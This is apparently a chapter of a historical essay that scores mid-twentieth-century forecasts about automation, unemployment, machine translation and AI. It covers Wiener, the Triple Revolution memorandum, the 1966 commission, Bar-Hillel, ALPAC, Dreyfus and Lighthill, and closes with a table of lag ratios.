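Keynes thought of unemployment as a temporary problem on the way to leisure, but Norbert Wiener thought it might be a catastrophe. Wiener (1949) wrote to the car workers' leader Walter Reuther shortly after refusing a large corporation's request for advice about making automatic controls. He suggested that the unions either produce the machines themselves and keep the profits for labour or try to suppress the idea, and he offered to support them either way. He expected a crisis in ten to twenty years, but thought it could come within two if a war took workers out of the factories.

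In his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener argued that an automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He expected the machines to take over low-level judgement in offices as well as factories. In a later edition he wrote that he had become less pessimistic after two meetings with business managers, who seemed aware of the danger.

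American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933. In 1969, at the end of Wiener's twenty-year forecast, it was 3.5%. The highest rates since his letter are 10.8%, in the 1982 recession, and 14.8%, for one month of the 2020 pandemic. His forecast has not come true in the 77 years since the letter, so its lag ratio is at least 77 ÷ 20, or about 3.9.

Language Log's *AI panics* says Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment failed because he underestimated how hard it would be for machines to recognise patterns and control complex movements. A reader replied there that he was not far off, since General Motors had a robot on its line by 1961 and Fiat was advertising a car "built by robots" by the end of the 1970s. Both are right, but the reader's point is more damaging to Wiener, because it shows that some of the machines arrived within twenty years without causing the unemployment he predicted.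 *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* estimates that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs to automation in the first wave, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. Yet the number of American factory jobs rose by about a fifth during the 1960s and did not peak until 1979.

Wiener also wrongly thought that the variety of crops and weather would protect farm labourers from the full pressure of the machines. According to the National Commission, the number of American farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The machines that replaced them were mostly tractors and harvesters, which needed no judgement. Keynes was closer in 1930, when he wrote that farming might soon see improvements as great as those in manufacturing.

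### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that went further than Wiener. The three revolutions were in automation, weapons and human rights. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, the policy adviser W. H. Ferry, the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald prepared the memorandum, and the signatories included the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin and the socialist writer Michael Harrington.

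The memorandum held that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would do so much of the work that people would earn less and less from their labour. Life reported that year that the signatories, whom it called "far-out thinkers", considered the American system of work and wages "no longer viable". They wanted the government to guarantee everyone, working or not, an adequate income "as a matter of right".

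*Beyond Automation* (*Monthly Review*, 1964) gives the clearest account of the reasoning. It argued that people can buy goods only if they have incomes, and that most incomes come from jobs. It reasoned that as productivity rises, fewer jobs are needed to make the same goods, so factories would be able to produce more while their customers could afford less. The article agreed with the memorandum and added that capitalism could not solve the problem.

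The mistake is in the second step. When a firm makes the same goods with fewer workers, the money it saves goes to the remaining workers as higher wages, to the owners as profits or to customers as lower prices, and most of these people spend it on something that somebody has to make. The argument would work if they hoarded the money, and people do something close to that in a slump, but the memorandum described a permanent condition. The memorandum suggested that the collapse was near but gave no date, so it has no lag ratio.

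### Middle managers

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, two business-school professors, had made a narrower forecast in the Harvard Business Review in 1958, under the title "Management in the 1980's". They used the phrase "information technology" for the combination of fast computers, mathematical methods of decision and programs that simulate thinking. They expected it to do to middle managers what time-and-motion study had done to factory hands. Specialists would work out the best way to make each routine decision and write it into a program. Planning would move up to a small group at the top, large companies would become more centralised, and many middle-management jobs would lose status and pay. (Simon, two years later, expected managers to plan *more*.)

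The claim about centralisation was never settled. In *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, Zannetos and Sertel (1970) listed Leavitt and Whisler among several writers who expected centralisation, and described the literature as a full spectrum of arguments. In *The Impact of Computers on Management*, Myers thought Leavitt and Whisler had extrapolated the fast progress of the 1950s into the 1980s.

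Middle managers did well for the first twenty years after Leavitt and Whisler predicted their demotion. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, Drucker mocked the stronger prediction that middle management would disappear by 1980, recalling that it began to boom just as experts were saying so. He later wrote in *Slimming Management's Midriff* that in many companies the middle ranks had grown three or four times faster than sales. Managers held 10.7% of American jobs in 1960 and 11.2% in 1980.

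According to *Middle Management Downsizing*, nearly all of the thousand largest American firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s. Many people blamed computers, although earlier research had found that computers increased the number of middle managers. The cuts came in the decade Leavitt and Whisler had named, which counts in their favour. But managers' share of all jobs kept rising, from 10.7% in 1983 to 14.6% in 2000 on a revised definition. If the forecast means that companies would need relatively fewer managers by the end of the 1980s, it is unresolved, with a lag ratio of at least 68 ÷ 31, or 2.2.

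### The commission of 1966

Congress created the National Commission in August 1964, following a decade in which unemployment had settled at a higher level after each recession. According to The New York Review of Books, the commission's purpose was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, Thomas Watson of IBM, and Reuther, who had received Wiener's letter.

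The commission treated unemployment as arithmetic. If each worker produces more every year and the number of people wanting work also grows, the country must produce more just to keep everyone busy, less an allowance for shorter hours:

output growth needed = productivity growth + labour force growth − fall in hours

For the decade after 1965, the US National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress expected annual growth of about 2.8% in productivity and 1.9% in the labor force, and a fall of about 0.3% a year in hours per worker. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year to stop unemployment rising. Between 1953 and 1960 output had grown by only 2.4% a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 points would have been enough to keep unemployment from rising. It blamed weak demand and concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", since machines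 determined which workers lost their jobs, while spending determined how many people were unemployed.

Its best evidence came from the tax cut of early 1964. If automation had left people unemployed because they lacked the skills for modern jobs, more spending should have helped mainly graduates. But employers who needed workers became less selective, and in 1965 the unemployment rate of people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while that of college graduates barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.4%.

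Unemployment kept falling, reaching 3.5% in 1969. The Vietnam War accounts for some of the fall, since the armed forces took in about 800,000 more people, or 1% of the labour force. But war spending also lowers unemployment by raising demand, so it hardly counts against the commission's explanation.

The commission also published Bureau of Labor Statistics projections for 1975, which can be compared with the bureau's later counts. The figures are percentages of all American jobs.

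| Occupation | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 12.2 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| Managers and proprietors | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| Clerical | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| Sales | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Craft workers and foremen | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Machine operatives | 18.4 | 16.7 | 15.2 |
| Labourers | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Service workers | 13.2 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
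| Farming | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

The bureau's projections for 1975 missed by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while assuming no change would have missed by 1.4. Its largest errors were projecting too many operatives, partly because 1975 was a recession year, and too few clerks. RAND's panel had expected automation to displace a quarter of the work force by 1975.

The commission was less accurate about unemployment. It assumed a rate of 3% for 1975, but the actual rate was 8.5%. Output had grown by about 3% a year since 1965, less than the 4% that the commission's formula required. The commission had said in advance that any rise in unemployment "will be the fault of public policy", a claim that no unemployment figure could refute. Still, there is good evidence that automation was not to blame. If machines had been putting people out of work, output per hour should have grown much faster.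 Instead, its growth slowed from nearly 3% a year before 1973 to about 1% for the rest of the decade, while unemployment rose.

The commission rejected the Triple Revolution's diagnosis but recommended a similar remedy, a guaranteed minimum income for families. It also recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work. Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency, though they agreed that the economic problems of the next decade could be solved.

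### Total jobs and particular jobs

The official employment figures leave little of Wiener's forecast or the memorandum's standing.

| Year | Unemployment | People in work | Share of adults in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 5.2% | 69 million | 55.7% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 78 million | 58.0% |
| 1982 | 9.7% | 100 million | 57.8% |
| 2000 | 4.0% | 137 million | 64.4% |
| 2024 | 4.0% | 161 million | 60.1% |

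The last column matters because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The figures in that column rose mainly because women took paid jobs. The record for men aged 25 to 54 gives the pessimists some support. The share of these men working or looking for work fell from about 97% in 1964 to about 89% in 2024, and the loss of factory jobs is one of several causes.

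The economist James Bessen found that of the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 American census, only one, the elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Some others disappeared for different reasons. Boarding-house keepers lost their customers, and telegraph operators lost their work when a new technology replaced the telegraph.

An occupation can lose nearly all its workers and remain on the list, so this finding can understate job losses. The United States had several hundred thousand telephone operators in 1970 and has a few thousand now. The number of typists declined similarly. The commission reported that coal-mining employment fell by 46% in seven years and that many farm workers "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Its figures also show that average unemployment understates how many people were affected. In 1964 about 3.9 million Americans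 were unemployed at any one time, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year.

The pay of those who kept working also changed. Simon had correctly forecast that workers would move out of factory and clerical jobs, but he got the date wrong. The economist David Autor calculated that sales, office, production and repair jobs, which mostly paid middling wages, made up 60% of American employment in 1979 and 46% in 2012, while jobs at both ends of the pay scale grew. Wages clearly followed this pattern only in the 1990s, when pay at the top and the bottom both rose relative to the middle. Over the whole period, pay at the top rose relative to the rest. The Triple Revolution was therefore partly right that machines would weaken the bargaining position of ordinary workers, even though those workers kept their jobs.

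Wiener and the memorandum both left out the effect of automation on demand. A machine that does the work of ten people removes ten jobs only if customers go on buying the same amount. Bessen's best example is the cash machine. Between 1988 and 2004 it helped cut the staff of a typical American city bank branch from 20 tellers to 13, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them. The total number of tellers hardly fell until the 2010s, when customers began to bank by phone. Farm jobs fell much earlier because people can eat only so much. Between 1947 and 1964 American farm output grew by 1.4% a year and productivity by 5.7%.

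The pessimists gave little thought to the new kinds of work people would need once demand in one industry was satisfied. Autor and three colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 60% of American workers were in kinds of job not listed in 1940. Keynes expected new uses for labour to turn up, but he thought people would want fewer of them than they did.

### Early, or wrong?

The usual defence of Wiener and the memorandum is that they were right but early. A Language Log reader argued in 2016 that computers can in principle replace almost all human labour, and that what is possible in principle will eventually be possible in practice.

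Wiener's date was still wrong, and a forecast of disaster went uncorrected for decades while employment more than doubled. But people kept most of the work in those decades because machines couldn't do it, as Simon's case showed. The record is therefore a poor guide to what will happen if later machines can also take the new jobs as fast as they appear.

Evidence from 2026 gives the defence some support. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month through the records of ADP, a payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower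 than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them, and absent where they mostly use it as a helper.

The same data show no general loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

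Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute that the pattern reported in an earlier version of the study is an early sign of displacement by AI. The main rival explanation is the sharp rise in interest rates from 2022, which hit some of the same industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They acknowledge that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that it shrinks when they control for education, and that it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the divergence.

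France, which has a different labour market, offers a partial check. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were leaving jobs too, so some of the missing hires may be vacancies that never opened. Firms that used AI intensively had no clear fall in total staff. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that nobody can yet measure the total effect, since the technology is too recent and firms' use of it still modest.

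These findings fit Wiener's forecast in one respect, because the exposed workers are mostly in offices and the machines are doing low-level judgement. But Wiener compared the machines to slaves and expected the pay of workers who competed with them to fall towards the slaves' level, whereas the American study found that the adjustment had come through the number of jobs and hardly at all through basic pay. So far the findings are closer to the commission's view that machines affect which workers lose out while total employment holds up. The evidence for Wiener's forecast would be much stronger if the gap spread to experienced workers, or if total employment fell while output kept growing.

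## Forecasts that machines would fail

Simon, Good and Wiener expected too much of machines too soon. Between 1960 and 1973 several critics made opposite forecasts, and people still quote them as having been right. Each critic combined up to three claims that need to be scored separately: that the methods of the day would stall, that success was many years off, and that it was impossible in principle.

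The lag ratio is little help with the last of these. Someone who says "never" has predicted an infinite number of years, so if the thing happens the ratio is zero, however long it took. Until it happens, nobody can prove the forecast right, just as nobody can prove Butler wrong that machines will one day rule us.

### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel began studying machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1951. A year later he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on it, but by the end of 1958 the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers. Bar-Hillel (1960) reviewed their work in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* and concluded that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". By high quality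 he meant that of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes.

He set out his argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

1. Suppose that *pen* can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Most languages use different words for these (French has *stylo* and *parc*), so a translator has to choose.
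2. Grammar does not help, because the sentence has the same structure either way.
3. The neighbouring words do not settle it by themselves. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose memorandum of 1949 had started much of the research, thought that anyone who saw enough words on either side could tell what a word meant. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only of intelligent readers. A program that linked *pen* with *inkstand* would translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrongly.
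4. Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
5. Supplying that one fact would not solve the problem, since the next sentence would need another. The machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Even that might not be enough, because people know more than they store. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven, and works this out only when it matters.

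He concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning.

Bar-Hillel was right that the methods of his day would stall. Oettinger (1963), who had built one of the first automatic dictionaries, broadly agreed with his critique. Masterman (1959), at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, disagreed. She proposed finding what Bar-Hillel's awkward sentences had in common and dealing with that, and argued that fully automatic and "reasonably idiomatic" translation was feasible. Such translation did eventually prove feasible, but her group never achieved it.

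The claim of impossibility was wrong. Today's language models translate John's pen as a playpen, but this is weak evidence because their training data includes many discussions of that famous sentence. Better evidence comes from a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, which uses new sentences with the same difficulty. In one, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big. A French translator has to know which object is too big, since the pronoun must match either *trophée*, which is masculine, or *valise*, which is feminine. By 2019 language models could correctly identify what the pronoun referred to in more than 90% of such sentences.

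Grammatical translation of general text came in about 2016, 56 years after Bar-Hillel's paper. Matching professional translators, the standard he had set, took longer. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their program had done so on Chinese news, but other researchers found that judges preferred the human versions when they read whole articles instead of single sentences. Language models, which take in a whole document at once, have since closed most of that gap for everyday text in the major languages. In 2025 the organisers of the field's yearly contest subtitled their findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Translation is still much worse for languages with little written text.

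In his survey of the research groups, Bar-Hillel wrote that he did not believe machines would ever consistently translate well unless their programs let them *learn*, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". Readers who know only the paper's appendix miss this condition. He also warned against programs that print the most likely translation, because their smooth text would sometimes be wrong and nothing would alert the reader. People now make the same complaint about language models.

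He was less careful about hardware. In 1959 he rejected a colleague's forecast that a machine able to read any printed page would exist within two years, and repeated the best estimates he knew of, which were five years. The first machine that could read almost any ordinary typeface went on sale in 1976. The five-year estimate was therefore also too early, with a lag ratio of 17 ÷ 5, or 3.4.

### A committee counts the cost

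Bar-Hillel's argument was philosophical, but the American agencies funding the research wanted to know whether it was worth the money, about $20 million over ten years. In 1964 they had the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) set up under John Pierce of Bell Labs, an early doubter of AI. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no program had yet produced a useful translation of ordinary scientific writing without human help, and that none was "in immediate prospect".

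The committee had good evidence for this. It printed translations of a Russian article on space biology by four systems. One turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets", and another turned cells of various tissues into "cages of different fabrics", choosing the wrong meaning for both nouns, as in the pen example. The hand-picked sentences of the 1954 Georgetown–IBM demonstration read better than any of them. In one test, people who read raw machine translations of physics papers worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. Having someone correct the output removed the savings, since the Air Force paid about $36 per thousand Russian words for corrected machine translation and $33 for an outside translator.

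ALPAC's forecast was the most cautious of the four and the most accurate. The committee thought a sudden success "very unlikely" but wrote that nobody could rule it out. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day but thought nobody could say when. The Canadian weather program came 11 years later, but it translated weather bulletins, which have a tiny vocabulary. Machine translation of general scientific text took about 50 years.

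The committee also foresaw how translators would work in the meantime. It praised a German military agency whose computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. Without the glossary, translators needed 66% more time on average. The committee also described a system in Luxembourg that searched earlier texts for the sentence most like the one being translated. Professional translators have used software of this kind since the 1990s.

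ALPAC underestimated the demand for translation. It found that there were more translators than jobs for them and saw no reason to mechanise such a small trade. Americans were spending about $22 million a year on translation, which would have bought at most 2.4 billion words at $9 per thousand, the lowest price any federal agency paid. In 2016 Google reported that it was translating more than 100 billion words a day. Nobody would have paid a translator for most of those words, which came from texts such as menus, messages and product reviews. The committee had measured demand at the price of human labour, so it missed the demand for free translation.

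### Dreyfus on chess and the racetrack

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) extended the criticism from translation to all of artificial intelligence. He compared the field's researchers with alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold the same way. He saw early success followed by stagnation in every area he examined. He also disputed a leading cyberneticist's claim that a program had found a geometry proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, pointing out that the proof was already credited to Pappus, around the year 300.

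Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He thought machines could handle simple association, such as looking words up in a dictionary, and simple formal problems, such as draughts. They could make a little progress on complex formal problems, such as chess. The fourth area covered activities that depend on meaning and context, including translation and the recognition of distorted patterns. He entered "None" in his table for the kinds of program that existed in this area.

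He argued that a chess player first notices something interesting in one part of the board and only then counts out moves, while a program has to count from the start, and the number of lines grows too fast. He admitted that for chess this was "only a practical objection", but he had a stronger argument about everyday life. Someone betting on a horse race can usually rely on the horse's age, jockey and record, but the deciding fact might be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just fought with the owner. Nobody can list every fact that might matter, so a machine that tried to check them all would never finish, and one that ignored most of them would sometimes miss the deciding fact.

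Chess programs soon improved more than Dreyfus had expected. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he acknowledged that a program called MacHack had beaten him, though he called himself a rank amateur. He added that the program seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as he would expect given the limits of digital computers. Another program earned the American title of master in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 32 years after the RAND paper. Deep Blue won by counting out possible moves on a scale he had thought impractical. He was more accurate when he suggested in passing that a player who chose the promising area and left the counting to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". Such partnerships beat both grandmasters and computers for some years after 1998, until human help no longer improved the computers' play.

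Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked another of Dreyfus's claims, that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. A Bell Labs engineer built an arm that played in the 1980s, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. According to Papert, Dreyfus habitually mistook his inability to imagine how a program could do something for a reason to think that none could. The same objection applies to Bar-Hillel's "imaginable program".

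However, Dreyfus was largely right about what would stall, at a time when the field's leaders were not. Muehlhauser considers his critique the most substantive of those years and guesses that he himself would have found it persuasive.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, wrote the *Lighthill Report* (1973) for the council that funded British university science. He described his survey as the view of a lay person after two months' reading and discussion. In his review of the report, McCarthy observed that Lighthill listed many people whose work he had consulted but cited no specific papers.

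Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but he criticized the work between them, especially the building of general-purpose robots. He blamed much of the field's disappointment on what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 250 options at each step, looking four steps ahead means examining 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, possibilities, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only about one step further. He concluded that programs worked when, and only when, people had put a great deal of their own knowledge of the problem into them.

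| Task | Lighthill's view, written in 1972 | When machines did it | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | About 1996: banks' machines read handwritten cheques | 24 |
| Recognising ordinary speech | Only tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, seemed feasible for programs that learn | 1997: dictation software for home computers | 25 |
| Translation good enough to sell | Poor prospects | 1976 for rough drafts; about 2016 for grammatical general text | 4 or 44 |
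| Robot with human-like hand-eye coordination and common sense | "Negligible hope" of approaching human levels | Unresolved | At least 54 |

Lighthill's verdict on robots has held for more than half a century. Household robots in 2026 still cannot handle objects reliably. He was also right to distrust the scientists who wrote to him in 1972 about machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years practical automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work in between, which included robotics. Practical automation mostly did become ordinary engineering, but researchers continued to work on robots.

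The combinatorial explosion is real, but programs can limit it by examining only the most promising options. If experience narrows 250 options to five at each step, looking four steps ahead means examining 625 possibilities instead of 3.9 billion. Go, a board game, offers about 250 moves a turn. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, because its neural networks had learned which moves were worth examining. Lighthill was right that the search has to be pruned, but he assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge for this. For games that turned out to be false, since later programs acquired the knowledge by playing against themselves. Lighthill also cited theorem-proving as a field where the explosion had made programs fail, and computers have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

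*Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) likens the current argument over whether AI is a true technological leap or a financial bubble to the Lighthill affair. AI could be both, since investors can lose money on a technology that works.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus gave much the same reason for expecting machines to fail. They argued that translation and judgement draw on a vast background of ordinary knowledge, which nobody can write down in full as facts and rules. Language models now have a good deal of that knowledge, which they learned from text rather than from hand-written rules.

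To train such a model, a computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what follows, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers to make the right answer more likely. Writers rarely state that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen, but they do write about putting pens into boxes and toddlers into pens. A model trained on such text rates the playpen as the more likely meaning.

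On one reading of this history, the sceptics were right, because rule-writing did stall and success came only from machines that learn, as Bar-Hillel had said it must in a neglected sentence. Dreyfus had quoted Shannon's suggestion that translation might need a new type of computer, and neural networks fit Shannon's description of it. Dreyfus later moved towards this view. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart wrote that neural networks might show that people can act intelligently without having a theory of the world, but they doubted that a network would generalise as we do unless it closely resembled a human brain.

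**The sceptics were wrong.** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a program cannot predict the next word well without understanding what came before. If so, Weaver was right about context and Bar-Hillel was wrong to call Weaver's argument a fallacy. Bar-Hillel had also dismissed the large-scale gathering of statistics about language as mostly a waste of researchers' time, but language models are built almost entirely from such statistics. They also run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had said could never do such work.

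Some critics today think the old argument still stands. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that text contains too little about the physical world to produce human-level intelligence. His view is close to that of Dreyfus, who said in 1972 that digital computers chiefly lacked a body.

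Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were right about the limits of programs made of handwritten rules, but wrong to extend those limits to computers in general. Dreyfus noted in his own book that a digital machine can imitate any device whose output is a precise mathematical function of its input. A neural network is such a device, so his argument could not rule out a digital computer that ran one. Bender and Koller dispute what a correct translation shows about understanding, which does not make the translation less correct. The claim about bodies has held up better, because the tasks that machines still do worst, such as clearing a kitchen table, need a body.

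### What the funding cuts did

A pessimistic forecast can help cause the failure it predicts, because research funders read it. ALPAC had asked for more money for the scientific study of language by computer, about $2.5 to $3 million a year, but a covering letter expressed fear that officials would take the report as a reason to stop funding that work too. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says that the report ended substantial American funding for the field for some twenty years and made interest in it "almost shameful".

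In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a forecaster can account for how publishing a forecast affects the outcome. When funders follow forecasts, however, more than one forecast may be consistent with the outcome it leads to. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success if funded and a 10% chance if not, and that funders pay only when the published forecast is at least 30%. A forecaster who announces 60% will be well calibrated, and so will one who announces 10%. Readers cannot tell from the outcomes which forecaster understood the project better.

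Other governments kept funding machine translation after the United States cut its support, which gives a partial check on how much the cuts mattered. Canada got its weather translator. The European Community supported Eurotra, a large rule-based project, through the 1980s, but it never produced a working system. The method that eventually led to today's translators came from IBM researchers, many of them specialists in speech recognition. In the late 1980s they had a computer compare the English and French records of the Canadian parliament and estimate which words corresponded. In 1966 there was too little digital text, and computers were too slow, to do this on a useful scale. The cuts probably delayed modest, useful systems in the United States by some years, but they can explain little of the fifty-year wait for good ones.

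Lighthill's report had a more local effect. An overview published with it describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, until a new programme took shape in 1982. Research continued elsewhere. Muehlhauser found that historians disagree about how bad the 1970s were, and one of them, Nils Nilsson, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Countries with better funding did not build a general-purpose robot in those years either, so the loss of British funding alone does not explain why Lighthill's forecast about robots came true.

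The funding cut most likely to have mattered followed a different sceptical work, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, which proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for such networks then "dwindled to almost nothing". Neural networks eventually translated John's story correctly, and the proofs did not cover networks with more layers, which could do what the simple ones could not. With steady funding, researchers might have found a good way to train these larger networks sooner. But the networks that translate well need billions of adjustable numbers and a large share of everything people have put online, and no budget in 1970 could have bought either.

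## Errors the forecasts share

Striking cases can make almost any pattern look general, so the table below lists all 42 events in the preceding cases for which a forecaster gave a usable date. The forecasts are scored as of December 2026.

The table leaves out Watkins's list and Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations because only a few of their items have a known date of arrival, and picking those few would bias the result. It also leaves out forecasts of a level, such as Keynes's for incomes in 2030, because they don't predict an event that can be dated. It omits Licklider's and McCarthy's forecasts because their ranges ran to 500 years, and the promise attributed to Minsky in *Life* because he probably never made it. Sceptics who said "never" are missing because they gave no number to divide by.

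The sign ≥ marks an unresolved forecast, whose lag ratio (years taken divided by years predicted) is only a minimum. Where RAND published only a range for its panel's median, the table uses the middle year. Some outcomes are open to dispute, and the table counts the Robbins conjecture as the important theorem and the models of 2026 as fulfilling Michie's, Minsky's and Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. A dash means the forecaster gave no view or nobody can judge it yet. "Information" covers storing, finding and sending records, and "judgement" covers recognising, understanding and reasoning.

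| Forecast | Kind | Made | Years predicted | Years taken | Lag ratio | Mechanism | Social effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: legal searching | Information | 1964 | 12.5 | 9 | 0.7 | – | – |
| RAND: stores linked to banks | Information | 1964 | 12.5 | 10 | 0.8 | – | – |
| RAND: central wiretapping | Information | 1964 | Over 60 | 49 | 0.8 | – | – |
| RAND: newspapers sent to homes | Information | 1964 | 36 | 32 | 0.9 | Wrong | – |
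| RAND: air traffic control | Information | 1964 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 | – | – |
| RAND: automatic libraries | Information | 1964 | 12.5 | 33 | 2.6 | – | – |
| Michie's poll: human-level system | Judgement | 1972 | 50 | 54 | 1.1 | – | – |
| Turing: imitation game | Judgement | 1950 | 50 | 74 | 1.5 | Mostly right | – |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | Judgement | 1965 | 35 | ≥61 | ≥1.7 | Right so far | – |
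| Kahn and Wiener: "true" AI | Judgement | 1967 | 33 | 59 | 1.8 | – | – |
| Minsky: AI substantially solved | Judgement | 1967 | 27.5 | 59 | 2.1 | – | – |
| RAND: IQ above 150 | Judgement | 1964 | 26 | 59 | 2.3 | – | – |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | Judgement | 1970 | 24 | ≥56 | ≥2.3 | – | – |
| RAND: diagnosis | Judgement | 1964 | 20.5 | 59 | 2.9 | – | – |
| Simon: any human work | Judgement | 1960 | 20 | ≥66 | ≥3.3 | – | Right, but late |
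| Bar-Hillel: reading any print | Judgement | 1959 | 5 | 17 | 3.4 | – | – |
| Good: useful artificial brain | Judgement | 1958 | 20 | ≥68 | ≥3.4 | – | – |
| Simon and Newell: theorem | Judgement | 1957 | 10 | 39 | 3.9 | Partly right | – |
| Simon and Newell: chess | Judgement | 1957 | 10 | 40 | 4.0 | Wrong | – |
| Simon and Newell: music | Judgement | 1957 | 10 | 40 | 4.0 | – | – |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | Judgement | 1962 | 16 | ≥64 | ≥4.0 | – | – |
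| RAND: automatic planning decisions | Judgement | 1964 | 15 | ≥62 | ≥4.1 | – | – |
| RAND: grammatical translation | Judgement | 1964 | 12.5 | 52 | 4.2 | – | – |
| RAND: brain linked to computer | Physical | 1964 | 46 | ≥62 | ≥1.3 | – | – |
| RAND: automated rapid transit | Physical | 1964 | 12.5 | 17 | 1.4 | – | – |
| RAND: automated highways and cars | Physical | 1964 | 36 | 56 | 1.6 | Wrong | – |
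| Merchant's engineers: centrally run plants | Physical | 1971 | 14 | 30 | 2.1 | Wrong | – |
| RAND: household and service robots | Physical | 1964 | 24 | ≥62 | ≥2.6 | – | – |
| Merchant's engineers: linked machine tools | Physical | 1971 | 19 | ≥55 | ≥2.9 | – | – |
| Thring: housework robot | Physical | 1964 | 20 | ≥62 | ≥3.1 | – | – |
| Wells: motorways | Physical | 1901 | 9 | 38 | 4.2 | Mostly right | Wrong |
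| Merchant's engineers: planning software | Physical | 1971 | 9 | ≥55 | ≥6.1 | – | – |
| Keynes: fifteen-hour week | Social | 1930 | 100 | ≥96 | ≥0.96 | Right | Not yet due |
| RAND: guaranteed living standard | Social | 1964 | 60 | ≥62 | ≥1.0 | – | Missed |
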